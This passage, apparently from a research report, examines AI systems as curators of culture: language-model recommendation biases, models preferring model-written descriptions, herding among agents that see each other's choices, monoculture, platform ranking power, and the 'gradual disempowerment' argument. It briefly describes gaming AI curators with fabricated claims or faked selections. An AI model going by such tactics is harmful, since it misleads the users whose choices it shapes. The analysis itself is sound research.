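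The wording of a request can change the result completely, as the last row of the table shows. Some of the niche films GPT-4 suggested may have been good choices that counted as misses because the dataset didn't include them. A milder instruction, to match how popular the user's usual choices are, reduced GPT-4's bias only from 1.5 to 1.4 times. In Monaco and colleagues' study, adding a short description of the buyer's circumstances reduced popular brands' advantage by about 10 to 20%. People who explain what they want may therefore get somewhat less obvious suggestions.

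### A preference for model-written text

Language models also respond to how a work is described. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models chose which item to recommend. Human assistants faced the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description.

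The last column of the table estimates GPT-4's share of recommendations in a larger field where it wrote one description in ten, assuming its odds against each human-written description stay the same. For products, those odds are 89 to 11, or about 8.1 to 1, so GPT-4's descriptions would win 0.1 × 8.1 / (0.1 × 8.1 + 0.9), or 47%, of recommendations.

| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text | Recommendations won with 10% of descriptions |
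|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 47% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 28% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 21% |

For papers and films, people also preferred GPT-4's text, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The comparison with people is rough because it included only 13 human assistants in total. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, models chose them about as often as people did.

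Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and detected no tendency for models to favour their own writing over that of other models. The analysis could have missed an advantage of less than about three percentage points, which would be tiny compared with the general preference for generated text. Żatuchin also found that the order of the two descriptions often decided the choice. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which keeps the order from favouring either writer but pulls the results towards 50%, so the underlying preference could be stronger than it appears in the table.

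A musician or author who writes their own descriptions may fare no better with a different chatbot, because the models share this preference. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a good language model to avoid a disadvantage. The advantage of using one would shrink as more people did, and disappear if everyone did.

The experiment tested descriptions, so it doesn't show that models prefer generated novels or songs to human-made ones. A human novelist can use a generated blurb, but generated works will usually come with generated descriptions, which could win them more recommendations than their quality justifies. If curators start to judge the full text of books, they might prefer generated books too.

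### Pages tailored to AI curators

An industry has grown up around getting clients into chatbots' answers. It is usually called generative engine optimisation, by analogy with search engine optimisation. Firms rewrite a client's pages, try to get other sites to write about the client, and track how often assistants mention it. Pitenin warns that a single check of one assistant mostly measures noise, because answers vary so much between attempts.

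Evidence is mixed on whether rewriting a page makes language models more likely to recommend it. Pitenin's review cites a 2024 study in which changes such as added statistics and more authoritative wording raised a source's visibility by up to about 40%. According to a later survey, that figure applies only to pages the system has already retrieved. Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite product pages without changing any facts, and the pages rose by only 0.02 places on average. The effect of having the real brand and product name was about 20 times as large.

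This result seems to conflict with Laurito and colleagues' finding that models strongly prefer generated descriptions. The difference could come from the newer models, from ranking five full pages instead of choosing between two short texts, or from original pages that were already professional marketing. The result at least suggests that polished prose gives little advantage over competitors who already write well.

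If honest rewriting achieves little, some sellers will be tempted to invent facts. Monaco and colleagues note that earlier experiments in which marketing language overcame a famous brand's advantage had included unverified or fabricated clinical claims. Makers of generated works could also produce the kinds of text that seem to get a work into an answer, such as reviews and blog posts, as cheaply as the works themselves. Each maker would have a reason to do this whatever the others did, and if all of them did it, a curator could learn much less from web mentions about which works people like.

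## Herding among AI agents that see each other's choices

When AI agents pick songs, products or papers for people, their picks can add to the play counts, reviews and citations that later agents read. Those agents might then herd, choosing works because earlier agents did. Two 2026 studies tested this by rerunning Music Lab's parallel worlds with language models in place of people.

### Thirteen models and 48 generated songs

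Hashemi and colleagues used the song generator Suno to make 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned about them in training. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It received the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics without hearing any music, and decided whether to recommend each one.

For each of 13 models, one independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw no recommendation counts. In eight other worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. Eight more worlds of the same size showed these counts and sorted the titles by them. The total across all models was 168,480 agents.

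The main measure of herding compares each song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*:

divergence = Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The divergence is zero when a world's shares match the independent shares. If two songs have independent shares of 60% and 40%, a world that ends at 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.23. A world that ends at 10% and 90% has a divergence of 0.55, although its shares are just as unequal.

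The models' mean divergence was about nine times the human benchmark from Music Lab when titles were in random order, and four times when they were sorted by popularity. The sorted average was 1.19, which is what agents would produce if they recommended only songs from a group that had won just 30% of independent recommendations. The human figure corresponds to a group that had won about three quarters.

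The gap is smaller in the sorted worlds because sorting affected people more. It raised the models' divergence by about 65% and nearly quadrupled people's. People favour the top of a list even when its order is random, whereas most of the models picked about equally from all positions.

The ninefold gap in divergence probably overstates the difference between models and people, because divergence increases more when a song's share starts near zero. A rise from 0.1% to 10% adds 0.46 to the divergence, while a rise from 2% to 12% adds 0.22. The models' independent choices were more concentrated than people's, so more of their songs probably started near zero. The gap in unpredictability is smaller. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, while the other models were more than twice as unpredictable.

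Even so, the effect of the counts was large. On average, 57% of recommendations went to different songs in two sorted worlds with the same model, compared with 7% in two groups that saw no counts. A Pólya urn with 48 identical songs gives about 50%, so the average model's results depended on chance about as much as if all the songs had been equally good.

### Capability and correction

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, scores on a general index of AI capability had a rank correlation of −0.85 with divergence in the sorted worlds and −0.55 in the random-order worlds, though the second figure could be due to chance. In the sorted worlds, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, diverged more than eight times as much. With so few models, the data can't separate the effect of general capability from the effect of reasoning before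 answering.

Less herding did not reliably lead to self-correction. In Music Lab, later choices matched the songs' appeal better than earlier choices did in nearly every world. Among the AI agents, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change in the sorted worlds was close to zero. Some capable models may have had little to correct, since GPT-5's results stayed close to its independent choices. That can't explain Gemma 3 4B, because in its sorted worlds a song's later success had a correlation of only 0.12 with its appeal, but 0.998 with its share among the first 30 agents. A longer run might still have corrected some of these errors.

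Letting agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of 4 reduced mean divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, but the share of recommendations that differed between worlds fell only from 57% to 48%.

Hashemi and colleagues also conclude that agents judged a song more favourably when it was already ahead. In Krumme and colleagues' analysis of Music Lab, popularity affected only which songs people tried. If popularity also affects an agent's verdict, a curator can't work out a song's quality by dividing the number of recommendations it received by the number of agents that read it.

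### A thousand agents choosing economics papers

Agents in the song experiment could recommend only songs they had first picked by title. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, removed this restriction. Each of 1,000 agents received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, in random order and without the authors' names. It then listed the papers it would read in full, and the list could be any length. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In five communities of 100, agents chose independently. In the other five, each agent could see how many earlier agents in its community had chosen each paper.

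| | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen by at least one of 500 agents | 90 | 73 |
| Papers that received 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Mean Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Choices that differ between two communities | 7% | 11% |

The counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already had. The papers' rankings with and without counts correlated at 0.95, and outcomes varied far less between communities than in the song experiment.

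Shorter lists may explain part of the rise in the Gini coefficient. If every agent gave the same list, the coefficient would be 0.85 with 17 papers on the list and 0.88 with 14. Chupilkin randomly discarded choices until all communities had the same number, and the gap remained. But an agent that shortens its list presumably drops the papers it finds least interesting, so random discarding doesn't fully rule out an effect of list length.

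The early choices give clearer evidence of feedback. With counts, if the first ten agents in a community chose a paper 10 percentage points more often than its general popularity would predict, the next 90 chose it about 3 points more often than predicted. Without counts, they chose it only 0.2 points more often.

A second experiment gave papers a random head start. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and set up 20 new communities of ten agents, in ten pairs. A random half of the papers started with five invented selections in one community of each pair, and the other half did in the other community. Agents chose a paper 60% of the time when it had the head start and 14.45% when it didn't. The advantage was 43 percentage points among the first five agents and 48 among the last five, so it showed no sign of fading.

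This gap overstates what one paper would gain from a head start. In each community, ten of the 20 papers had a head start, and they may have drawn choices away from the other ten, which would widen the gap. Ten agents are also too few to show whether the lead would eventually shrink. In the first experiment, a middling paper was unlikely to get five selections before its rivals had any, which helps explain why chance made so little difference there. Someone who can fake selections could give a paper that lead.

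### Agreement without contact

Attention became concentrated partly because agents that share a model tend to choose the same works, even if they never see each other's choices. When agents can see how many times each work has been chosen, they also tend to favor works that others have already picked, which concentrates attention further. The table shows the mean Gini coefficient with and without visible counts to separate the two effects.

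| Who chose | No counts | Counts, random order | Counts, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, songs | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Eight non-reasoning models, songs | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Five reasoning models, songs | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, papers | 0.75 | 0.84 | – |

In Chupilkin's experiment, the 8,646 choices made by 500 independent agents had a Gini coefficient of 0.753. This is much closer to the 0.85 that identical lists would give than to the roughly 0.13 expected if each agent had picked 17 papers at random. Twenty-four papers received no picks, although all of them had passed review at a leading journal.

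The songs and papers involved different tasks, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Among the songs, counts increased inequality less for reasoning models than for people, but the reasoning models' choices were much more concentrated even without counts. Hiding counts from such models would therefore leave most of the inequality.

Agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because agents may choose the same paper for good reasons. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independent judges would do. Chupilkin had no human readers choosing from the same abstracts, but did compare the agents' independent choices with citations and download clicks, finding rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.04. This suggests that the agents' favourites differed considerably from those of human researchers. It doesn't show that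 the agents chose badly, because the papers were less than two years old and citations also depend partly on luck.

### Repeatable but arbitrary

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker alone. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own judgement instead, it would bring new information and might spot someone the algorithm had underrated. Each firm can still do better for itself by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

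The loss can be small. In one of their examples, the two hires are worth about 4% less than if both firms had used their own judgement. For some kinds of error, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps.

With attention, the larger danger is that nobody notices a good work. Suppose ten magazines each have room to feature one new novel. An editor has a 50% chance of picking the best one, and a language model has a 60% chance. If the editors make independent errors, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them features the best novel. If all ten use the model and it gives them the same pick, the chance is 60%. Each magazine is more likely to choose the best novel with the model, but there is a 40% chance that none of them features it.

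When one model curates for everyone, success can also be repeatable but still arbitrary, because it depends partly on the model's errors instead of the luck of early choices. Suppose a curator has 10,000 songs and room for 100, and its scores have a correlation of 0.75 with the songs' true appeal. If history ran again with the same model, the same 100 songs would win, so a test with parallel worlds would find no arbitrary concentration. But only about 32 of those songs are among the best 100. A different model with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would also pick about 32 of the best 100, and the two lists would share only about 16 songs. The other 84 songs on the first list won partly because of the first model's particular errors.

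To detect this, an experiment has to change the model as well as rerun history. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which shopping agents chose among eight products on a simulated site. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands got no sales from any of the three. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row. A seller could therefore lose customers because of a software update, even if neither the product nor anyone's taste had changed.

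A model's quirks can be worse for makers than ordinary bad luck. A novelist who is unlucky with one book may do better with the next, but one whose style the model underrates is likely to be passed over every time until the model changes.

### Separate groups and mixed models

Raghavan has since reassessed the case against monoculture with Hedden. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject most objections to it, and find the objection that it limits exploration perhaps the most compelling. In their model, people choose between two options, and each person takes the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares the same record and the better option has an unlucky start, people can abandon it for good. They prove that separate groups with their own records identify the better option more often in the long run. For example, if one group has a 20%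 chance of abandoning the better option, five independent groups have a 0.03% chance of all doing so.

Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture rests largely on hiring, where two firms can't employ the same person, so even firms that agree on a ranking have to try candidates further down. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a hiring market. These reassurances apply less well to songs and books, because everyone can choose the same one. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar exception for film awards, which could all go to the same actor. They also point out that most large platforms explore deliberately, and that differences in people's tastes can produce exploration without anyone planning it.

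Another remedy is to average the scores of several models. With five models like the one in the song example, the correlation with true appeal would rise from 0.75 to 0.93 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.83 if they shared half of the variance in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more in their errors. Combining the best models may therefore help less than their number suggests.

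### Agents that choose for real users

Agents with the same model agree without any contact, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to real assistants because it requires only that many people use the same model. Real users' histories and requests differ more than the short profiles in the song experiment, so their assistants' choices should vary more. Chupilkin's agents had no individual profiles, so the figure of 0.753 probably overstates how concentrated the choices of personalised assistants would be.

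Feedback requires one agent's choices to affect what later agents choose. Agents rarely see a list of what other agents chose, but they do see public signs of popularity. Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents were more likely to choose products with more reviews. Agents that buy, play or cite things for their users could add to such numbers. If an assistant only makes suggestions, its user can turn down a poor one before it adds to any count.

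The size of the effect in real markets is unknown. Lyrics leave out much of what people enjoy in a song, and neither study had a matched human group doing the same task. Newer models than those in either study are already in use, and they should herd less if herding does decline with capability. Chupilkin's agents only planned what to read. An agent that read a popular paper might find it disappointing and stop recommending it, which would give later agents better information than a count of how many agents planned to read it.

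Each population in these experiments used a single model, whereas real users have assistants from several companies. Different models might reduce each other's herding, or they might all follow the same counts. Neither study mixed models or let people and agents choose in the same world.

Data from a live platform are harder to interpret. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the first 12 days of Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and vote. Upvotes were more unequally distributed than posts, with Gini coefficients of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts per account. Accounts that joined early had more upvotes, but they also had more time to collect them. Many posts were formulaic messages for creating crypto tokens, which may have deserved little attention, and some of the accounts may have belonged to people.

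## The power of whoever controls the ranking

Whoever controls a ranking can change what people attend to without changing the works or the people.

### What a place on a playlist is worth

*Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2020) estimated the effect of Spotify playlists by tracking songs' streams around the day they joined or left one. Comparing songs on a playlist with songs off it would exaggerate the effect, because editors choose songs they expect to do well. For example, "What Ifs" by Kane Brown was already on playlists with 11.6 million followers in total when Spotify added it to Today's Top Hits, its most-followed playlist, in October 2017. The total rose to 29.2 million, and the song's daily US streams rose by about 100,000. When Spotify removed the song from the playlist four weeks later, daily streams fell by about as much.

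On average, a place on Today's Top Hits added about 260,000 streams a day worldwide, or one for every 71 of the list's 18.5 million followers. Songs stayed on the list for about 75 days and gained an average of 19.4 million extra streams each, worth about $77,000 in royalties. The table compares this with two other kinds of list.

| List in 2017 | Who chooses the songs | Comparison | Extra streams per song |
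|---|---|---|---|
| Today's Top Hits | Spotify's editors | Before and after joining or leaving | 19.4 million |
| New Music Friday (US), first place | Spotify's editors | Different ranks on different countries' lists | About 14 million |
| Global Top 50 | Nobody, since it follows the previous day's streams | Songs just on the list and just off it | About 3 million |

The gain from appearing on Today's Top Hits is almost a quarter of the streams that songs on that list typically received, compared with only 3.3% for the Global Top 50. Popularity charts may therefore add little to the success of songs that are already hits. The estimates for Today's Top Hits come from songs that were already in a country's top 200, so they don't show how much the list would help an unknown song. Because listeners' time is limited, many of the extra streams would probably have gone to other songs otherwise.

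Spotify's editors controlled 24 of the 25 most-followed playlists. Their playlists had more than three quarters of all followers of the top 1,000 playlists, while those of the three major record companies had about 7%.

Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024), in *Platform Power Struggle*, estimated the combined effect of 3,267 playlists of new music. These playlists accounted for 16% of streams of top-200 songs at the start of 2020, up from 12% in 2017. Some belong to record companies and other curators, so not all of this influence is Spotify's, but the estimate leaves out personalised recommendations. Playlists can make a large difference to one song even though most listening to hits doesn't depend on them.

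### Re-ranking a feed can change opinions

Whoever controls a ranking can also affect what people think. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, run without X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, and a language model searched it for posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence.

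The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension changed the feed on the last seven. For one group, it moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Afterwards, participants rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. For another group, the extension added such posts, and participants' ratings were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are quite uncertain, and the first effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.06. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

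Two larger experiments tested whether ranking has similar effects over longer periods. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 people one of five alternative rankings or the ordinary one on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The alternatives included favouring posts likely to appeal to both parties and adding news from reliable sources. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023.

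| Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|
| Hostile posts pushed down for a week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Hostile posts added for a week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Five alternative rankings for six months | Gap between ratings of own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |
| X's ranking switched on for seven weeks | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
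| X's ranking switched off for seven weeks | No detectable change |

In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 42.5% of answers from people moved to the ranked feed matched Republican priorities, compared with 37.8% from those who stayed on the chronological feed. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following such accounts. This may explain why switching it off had no effect, and why an earlier experiment that replaced ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones found no change in political attitudes. However, the people who started on the chronological feed were a minority and may respond differently from other users.

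All these effects are small for each person, but a platform can apply a change to everyone at once and may lose little by doing so. Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in engagement. Stray and colleagues' rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. If several rankings are about equally profitable, the platform's owner can choose among them for other reasons.

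### What an advertising-funded curator would choose

A curator designed only to maximize advertising revenue still has to give creators a reason to make things people want to watch. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models how such a curator would divide attention among creators.

In their model, the quality of a video is its creator's ability, *θ*, multiplied by the effort the creator puts in. An audience of *X* viewers is worth *u*(*X*) to the creator, who will put in up to that much effort to get it. Watching anything, including an advertisement, costs a viewer *c*. Viewers benefit only from videos on their favourite topic, in proportion to quality. The platform adds advertisements until viewers would do better to leave, so it earns more when the videos are worth more to them. If it knows everyone's ability and tastes, it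 chooses each creator's audience to maximise

(number of interested viewers in the audience) × (average value they place on quality) × *θ* × *u*(*X*) − *c* × *X*

Suppose there are four topics with 100 fans each, everyone values a point of quality at 1 and gives up 10 to watch, and *u*(*X*) is the square root of *X*.

| Creator's ability | Audience | Effort | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
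| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 225 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 400 | 20 | 80 |

Chen and colleagues call the jump between the first two rows an attention cliff. Giving a creator a small audience is never worthwhile, because it motivates too little effort. With 25 viewers, the creator of ability 1.1 would make a video of quality 5.5, below the 10 needed to make it worth watching. With all 100 fans, quality reaches 11. The creator of ability 0.9 would reach only 9 even with all 100, and so gets no audience.

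Above an ability of 2, the platform also shows the video to people who don't care about the topic. At an ability of 3, those 125 viewers lose a total of 1,250 points, but the larger audience motivates the creator to raise quality from 30 to 45, which is worth 1,500 points to the 100 fans. A creator of ability 4 therefore gets four times the audience of a creator of ability 2. Small differences in talent matter here because the platform uses exposure to motivate creators, whereas in Rosen's theory they matter because listeners seek out the best performer.

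An irrelevant recommendation doesn't necessarily mean the platform is working against viewers. With full information, a curator working only for viewers would choose the same audiences as an advertising-funded platform. But viewers would keep the benefit, which the platform uses up by showing them advertisements.

An advertising-funded platform and a curator working for viewers choose differently when they can't tell how much each viewer cares about quality. If all fans of a topic watch the same videos, the platform can show only as many advertisements as the least keen fan will accept. Better videos then bring the platform less than they are worth to viewers, so it excludes more creators and gives others smaller audiences. If the value fans place on a point of quality were spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, a topic would need 56% more fans to survive on the platform than under the curator working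 for viewers.

Real platforms also pay some creators. When Chen and colleagues add payments to the model, the money goes mainly to the most able creators, for whom more exposure is an inefficient reward. The platform in the model uses exposure to motivate effort, so the model probably applies less well to generated videos. If a maker's effort barely affects a generated video's quality, the platform gains little by promising that maker an audience.

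### Conflicts of interest

A curator may favour works because they cost it less. Independent labels' music is widely thought to be cheaper for Spotify than major labels'. Independent labels' share of promotion on new-music playlists, weighted by followers, rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020, partly because Spotify tested many more independent songs and found more that listeners liked.

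Aguiar and colleagues also tested for bias by comparing how songs performed after being promoted. If promoted independent songs do worse than promoted major-label songs, the curator has probably held them to a lower standard. By this test, Spotify favoured independent music more than the major labels' own playlists did. But so did other curators, who don't pay Spotify's royalties. The result could reflect the major labels' bias towards their own songs as much as Spotify's wish to save money.

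Listeners may not resist this kind of steering. In an experiment, the online radio service Pandora played more or less of each major label's music without a significant negative reaction from listeners.

The incentive is stronger when the curator owns the works. A billion streams earn rights holders about $4 million at the average rate in Aguiar and Waldfogel's calculation. A music service that generated its own songs for sleep or study could put those songs on its playlists and keep that money. Listeners might not mind if the songs were good enough, but musicians would lose income to a competitor that also controls the ranking.

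Curators can also sell influence over the ranking. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, labels and artists mark songs as priorities, which makes the system more likely to recommend them but doesn't guarantee that it will. In return, Spotify takes 30% of the recording royalties from those songs' streams in the parts of the service where the programme applies, according to LANDR's *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?*. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists those parts as Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of personalised mix.

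The commission also covers plays that would have happened anyway. A song that would earn $1,000 in these places without the programme earns $700 from the same plays with it, so plays have to rise by 43% before the artist gains. If all artists joined, they would all pay the commission without gaining an advantage over each other. An artist who refused could still lose exposure to those who joined.

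A subscriber sued Spotify over Discovery Mode in November 2025, calling the programme "modern payola", after the old practice of paying radio stations to play records. Spotify replied that the programme "doesn’t buy plays", doesn't affect editorial playlists and is clearly disclosed, as Rolling Stone India reported. A federal judge sent the case to arbitration and dismissed the class action claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*. The decision leaves open whether the programme misleads listeners.

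A curator can also withhold exposure from a whole class of works, as Deezer does with AI-generated music. Deezer announces its policy, so musicians and listeners can object to it. Demotion inside a ranking is harder to notice. Gauthier and colleagues had to collect posts from hundreds of users' feeds to establish that X's algorithm demoted traditional media and promoted conservative content. Even with that data, it was unclear whether anyone at X had intended the pattern.

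### When AI both makes and selects culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over culture even if no company or AI system tries to take it from them. Culture has so far depended on people to make works, pass them on and enjoy them. A style or idea that people disliked, or that badly harmed those who adopted it, had trouble spreading. If AI systems take over more of this work, culture can change in ways that suit those systems better than they suit people. The same could happen in the economy and in government, and a loss of influence in one area would make losses in the others harder to correct.

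Drift can begin while people still make most of the choices. Suppose people pick style A over style B 60% of the time, but AI agents pick it only 30% of the time. Once agents make more than a third of the choices, B gets most of the picks. If makers then produce more of whatever gets picked, A becomes rarer even though most people prefer it.

The argument describes a possible mechanism, but nobody has measured how strong it is. There are some signs that AIs can choose differently from people. Language models prefer model-written product descriptions that people don't, and Chupilkin's agents chose economics papers that had little in common with the most downloaded ones. But music services still earn their money from human listeners, and while they do, songs that nobody wants to hear should lose out, though songs that hold people's attention without satisfying them may not. The risk seems greater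 where agents make up much of the audience, as they might for research papers or product reviews.

### Ways around the curator

Listeners have more freedom than the size of the playlist effects might suggest. A Spotify user can skip any song, search for another, or move to a competing service. Even if Netflix recommended titles at random, its engagement would fall by only an estimated 16%. In Chen and colleagues' model, the possibility of leaving limits the number of advertisements.

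This freedom protects audiences better than it protects creators. Listeners can ignore a playlist they find dull, but a musician left off a playlist can't make its followers search for an unfamiliar name. Those followers also have little reason to leave over the omission, because they can't miss a song they have never heard of.

Many people keep the default feed even when switching is easy. Before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of participants used X's ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Some of the 76% surely preferred the ranked feed, since it increased engagement in the experiment. People can also rely less on the curator by following people they trust, but X's ranking influenced whom they followed. Someone who switches to the chronological feed may therefore still see posts from accounts that the algorithm led them to follow.

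### Laws, audits and outside feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of these systems that doesn't rely on profiling. They have to assess the risks their systems create, for example to elections or children, and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties cover platforms that host users' uploads, so they don't apply to a service like Netflix that licenses its whole catalogue.

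A feed without profiling isn't necessarily neutral. A chronological feed would meet the requirement, but so would a list of the most popular posts, which left nearly all posts unseen in Morini and colleagues' simulation. Chen and colleagues predict from their model that limits on the use of personal data could hurt niche topics, because a platform that knows less about its viewers finds it harder to serve small audiences profitably. The privacy benefits may still justify the limits.

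Enforcement has so far dealt more with transparency and design than with which works a platform favours. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertisement archive and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. In January 2026 it extended a separate investigation of X's recommender system to cover the system's move to a model based on Grok. In February it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing its endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations.

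Courts can enforce the Act too. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling. The apps had been switching people back to the profiled feed. Since so many people stay with the default, a setting that keeps reverting to it gives them little choice.

Favouritism is harder to prove. An auditor could use Aguiar and colleagues' test of how promoted works perform afterwards, but would need to know which works the platform promoted and why. Since October 2025, the Act has let approved researchers request internal data, but only to study risks to society in the EU, so a musician's complaint about a playlist may not qualify. Elsewhere, platforms have increasingly restricted researchers' access, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social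 Media Platforms* (2026) notes.

Browser extensions let researchers test a ranking without the platform's permission, but they are expensive and reach only volunteers on desktop computers. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

The same technology could let people choose a curator other than the platform. Stray and colleagues in effect ran five alternative curators on three major platforms for six months. Their extension could reorder only the 30 to 50 posts the platform had already selected, although some versions also added posts from elsewhere. An outside curator can't show a post that the platform's candidate search missed unless it has its own way to find posts.

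The social network Bluesky avoids this problem by opening its stream of public posts to outside developers, who can build feeds that any user can select. If a feed's maker starts selling places in it, users can switch to another feed and keep their account and the people they follow. They still have to notice the change, and someone has to pay for running each feed. A music service could similarly open its catalogue to outside curators, but it would give up some of its ability to steer listeners towards songs that cost it less.

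## Aligning a curator with the people it serves

A curator that is independent of the platform still needs some measure of what is good for its users. Most platforms use engagement.

### Engagement as an objective

A typical feed, like X's, ranks works by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of actions such as a click, a comment or a long view. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report what platform staff and academics agreed on at a workshop. They point out that a company can rank by predicted clicks while pursuing a different goal, such as the number of people who come back each day.

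Behaviour is useful evidence because every session produces more of it without anyone having to answer a question. Watching a documentary for an hour also takes more commitment than saying in a survey that you like documentaries. Behaviour can reveal tastes that people can't describe or would rather not admit. Bots can fake it, as they do on Deezer, but a platform can look for them.

Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform longer. Cunningham and colleagues report that people whom Facebook and Instagram moved to a mostly chronological feed in 2020 spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The ranked feeds also used other signals, such as measures of quality, so predicted engagement may not explain all of the difference.

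But more time on a platform isn't always good for the user. Suppose people watch work A for 30 minutes and 40% are glad afterwards that they did, while they watch work B for 20 minutes and 80% are glad. For simplicity, assume that those who are glad watch for as long as those who aren't.

| | Work A | Work B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched per viewer | 30 | 20 |
| Minutes people are glad of, per viewer | 12 | 16 |
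| Minutes people are glad of, per hour watched | 24 | 48 |

Suppose people watch work A for longer, but work B gives them more minutes they are glad of. A curator that maximises watch time picks A, and one that maximises minutes people are glad of picks B. The choice matters most when the attention budget is fixed, because every hour people spend watching A leaves an hour less for works like B.

### When impulses and considered preferences differ

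A platform that gives people more of what they consume can make them worse off, even if its only goal is to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

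In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. An item in the feed is worth *v* on average to the reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side wants another with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side can still keep the user there, with probability *p* after each item. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. The average visit then has these properties:

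number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those the user fails to resist. If the value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table shows results for *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
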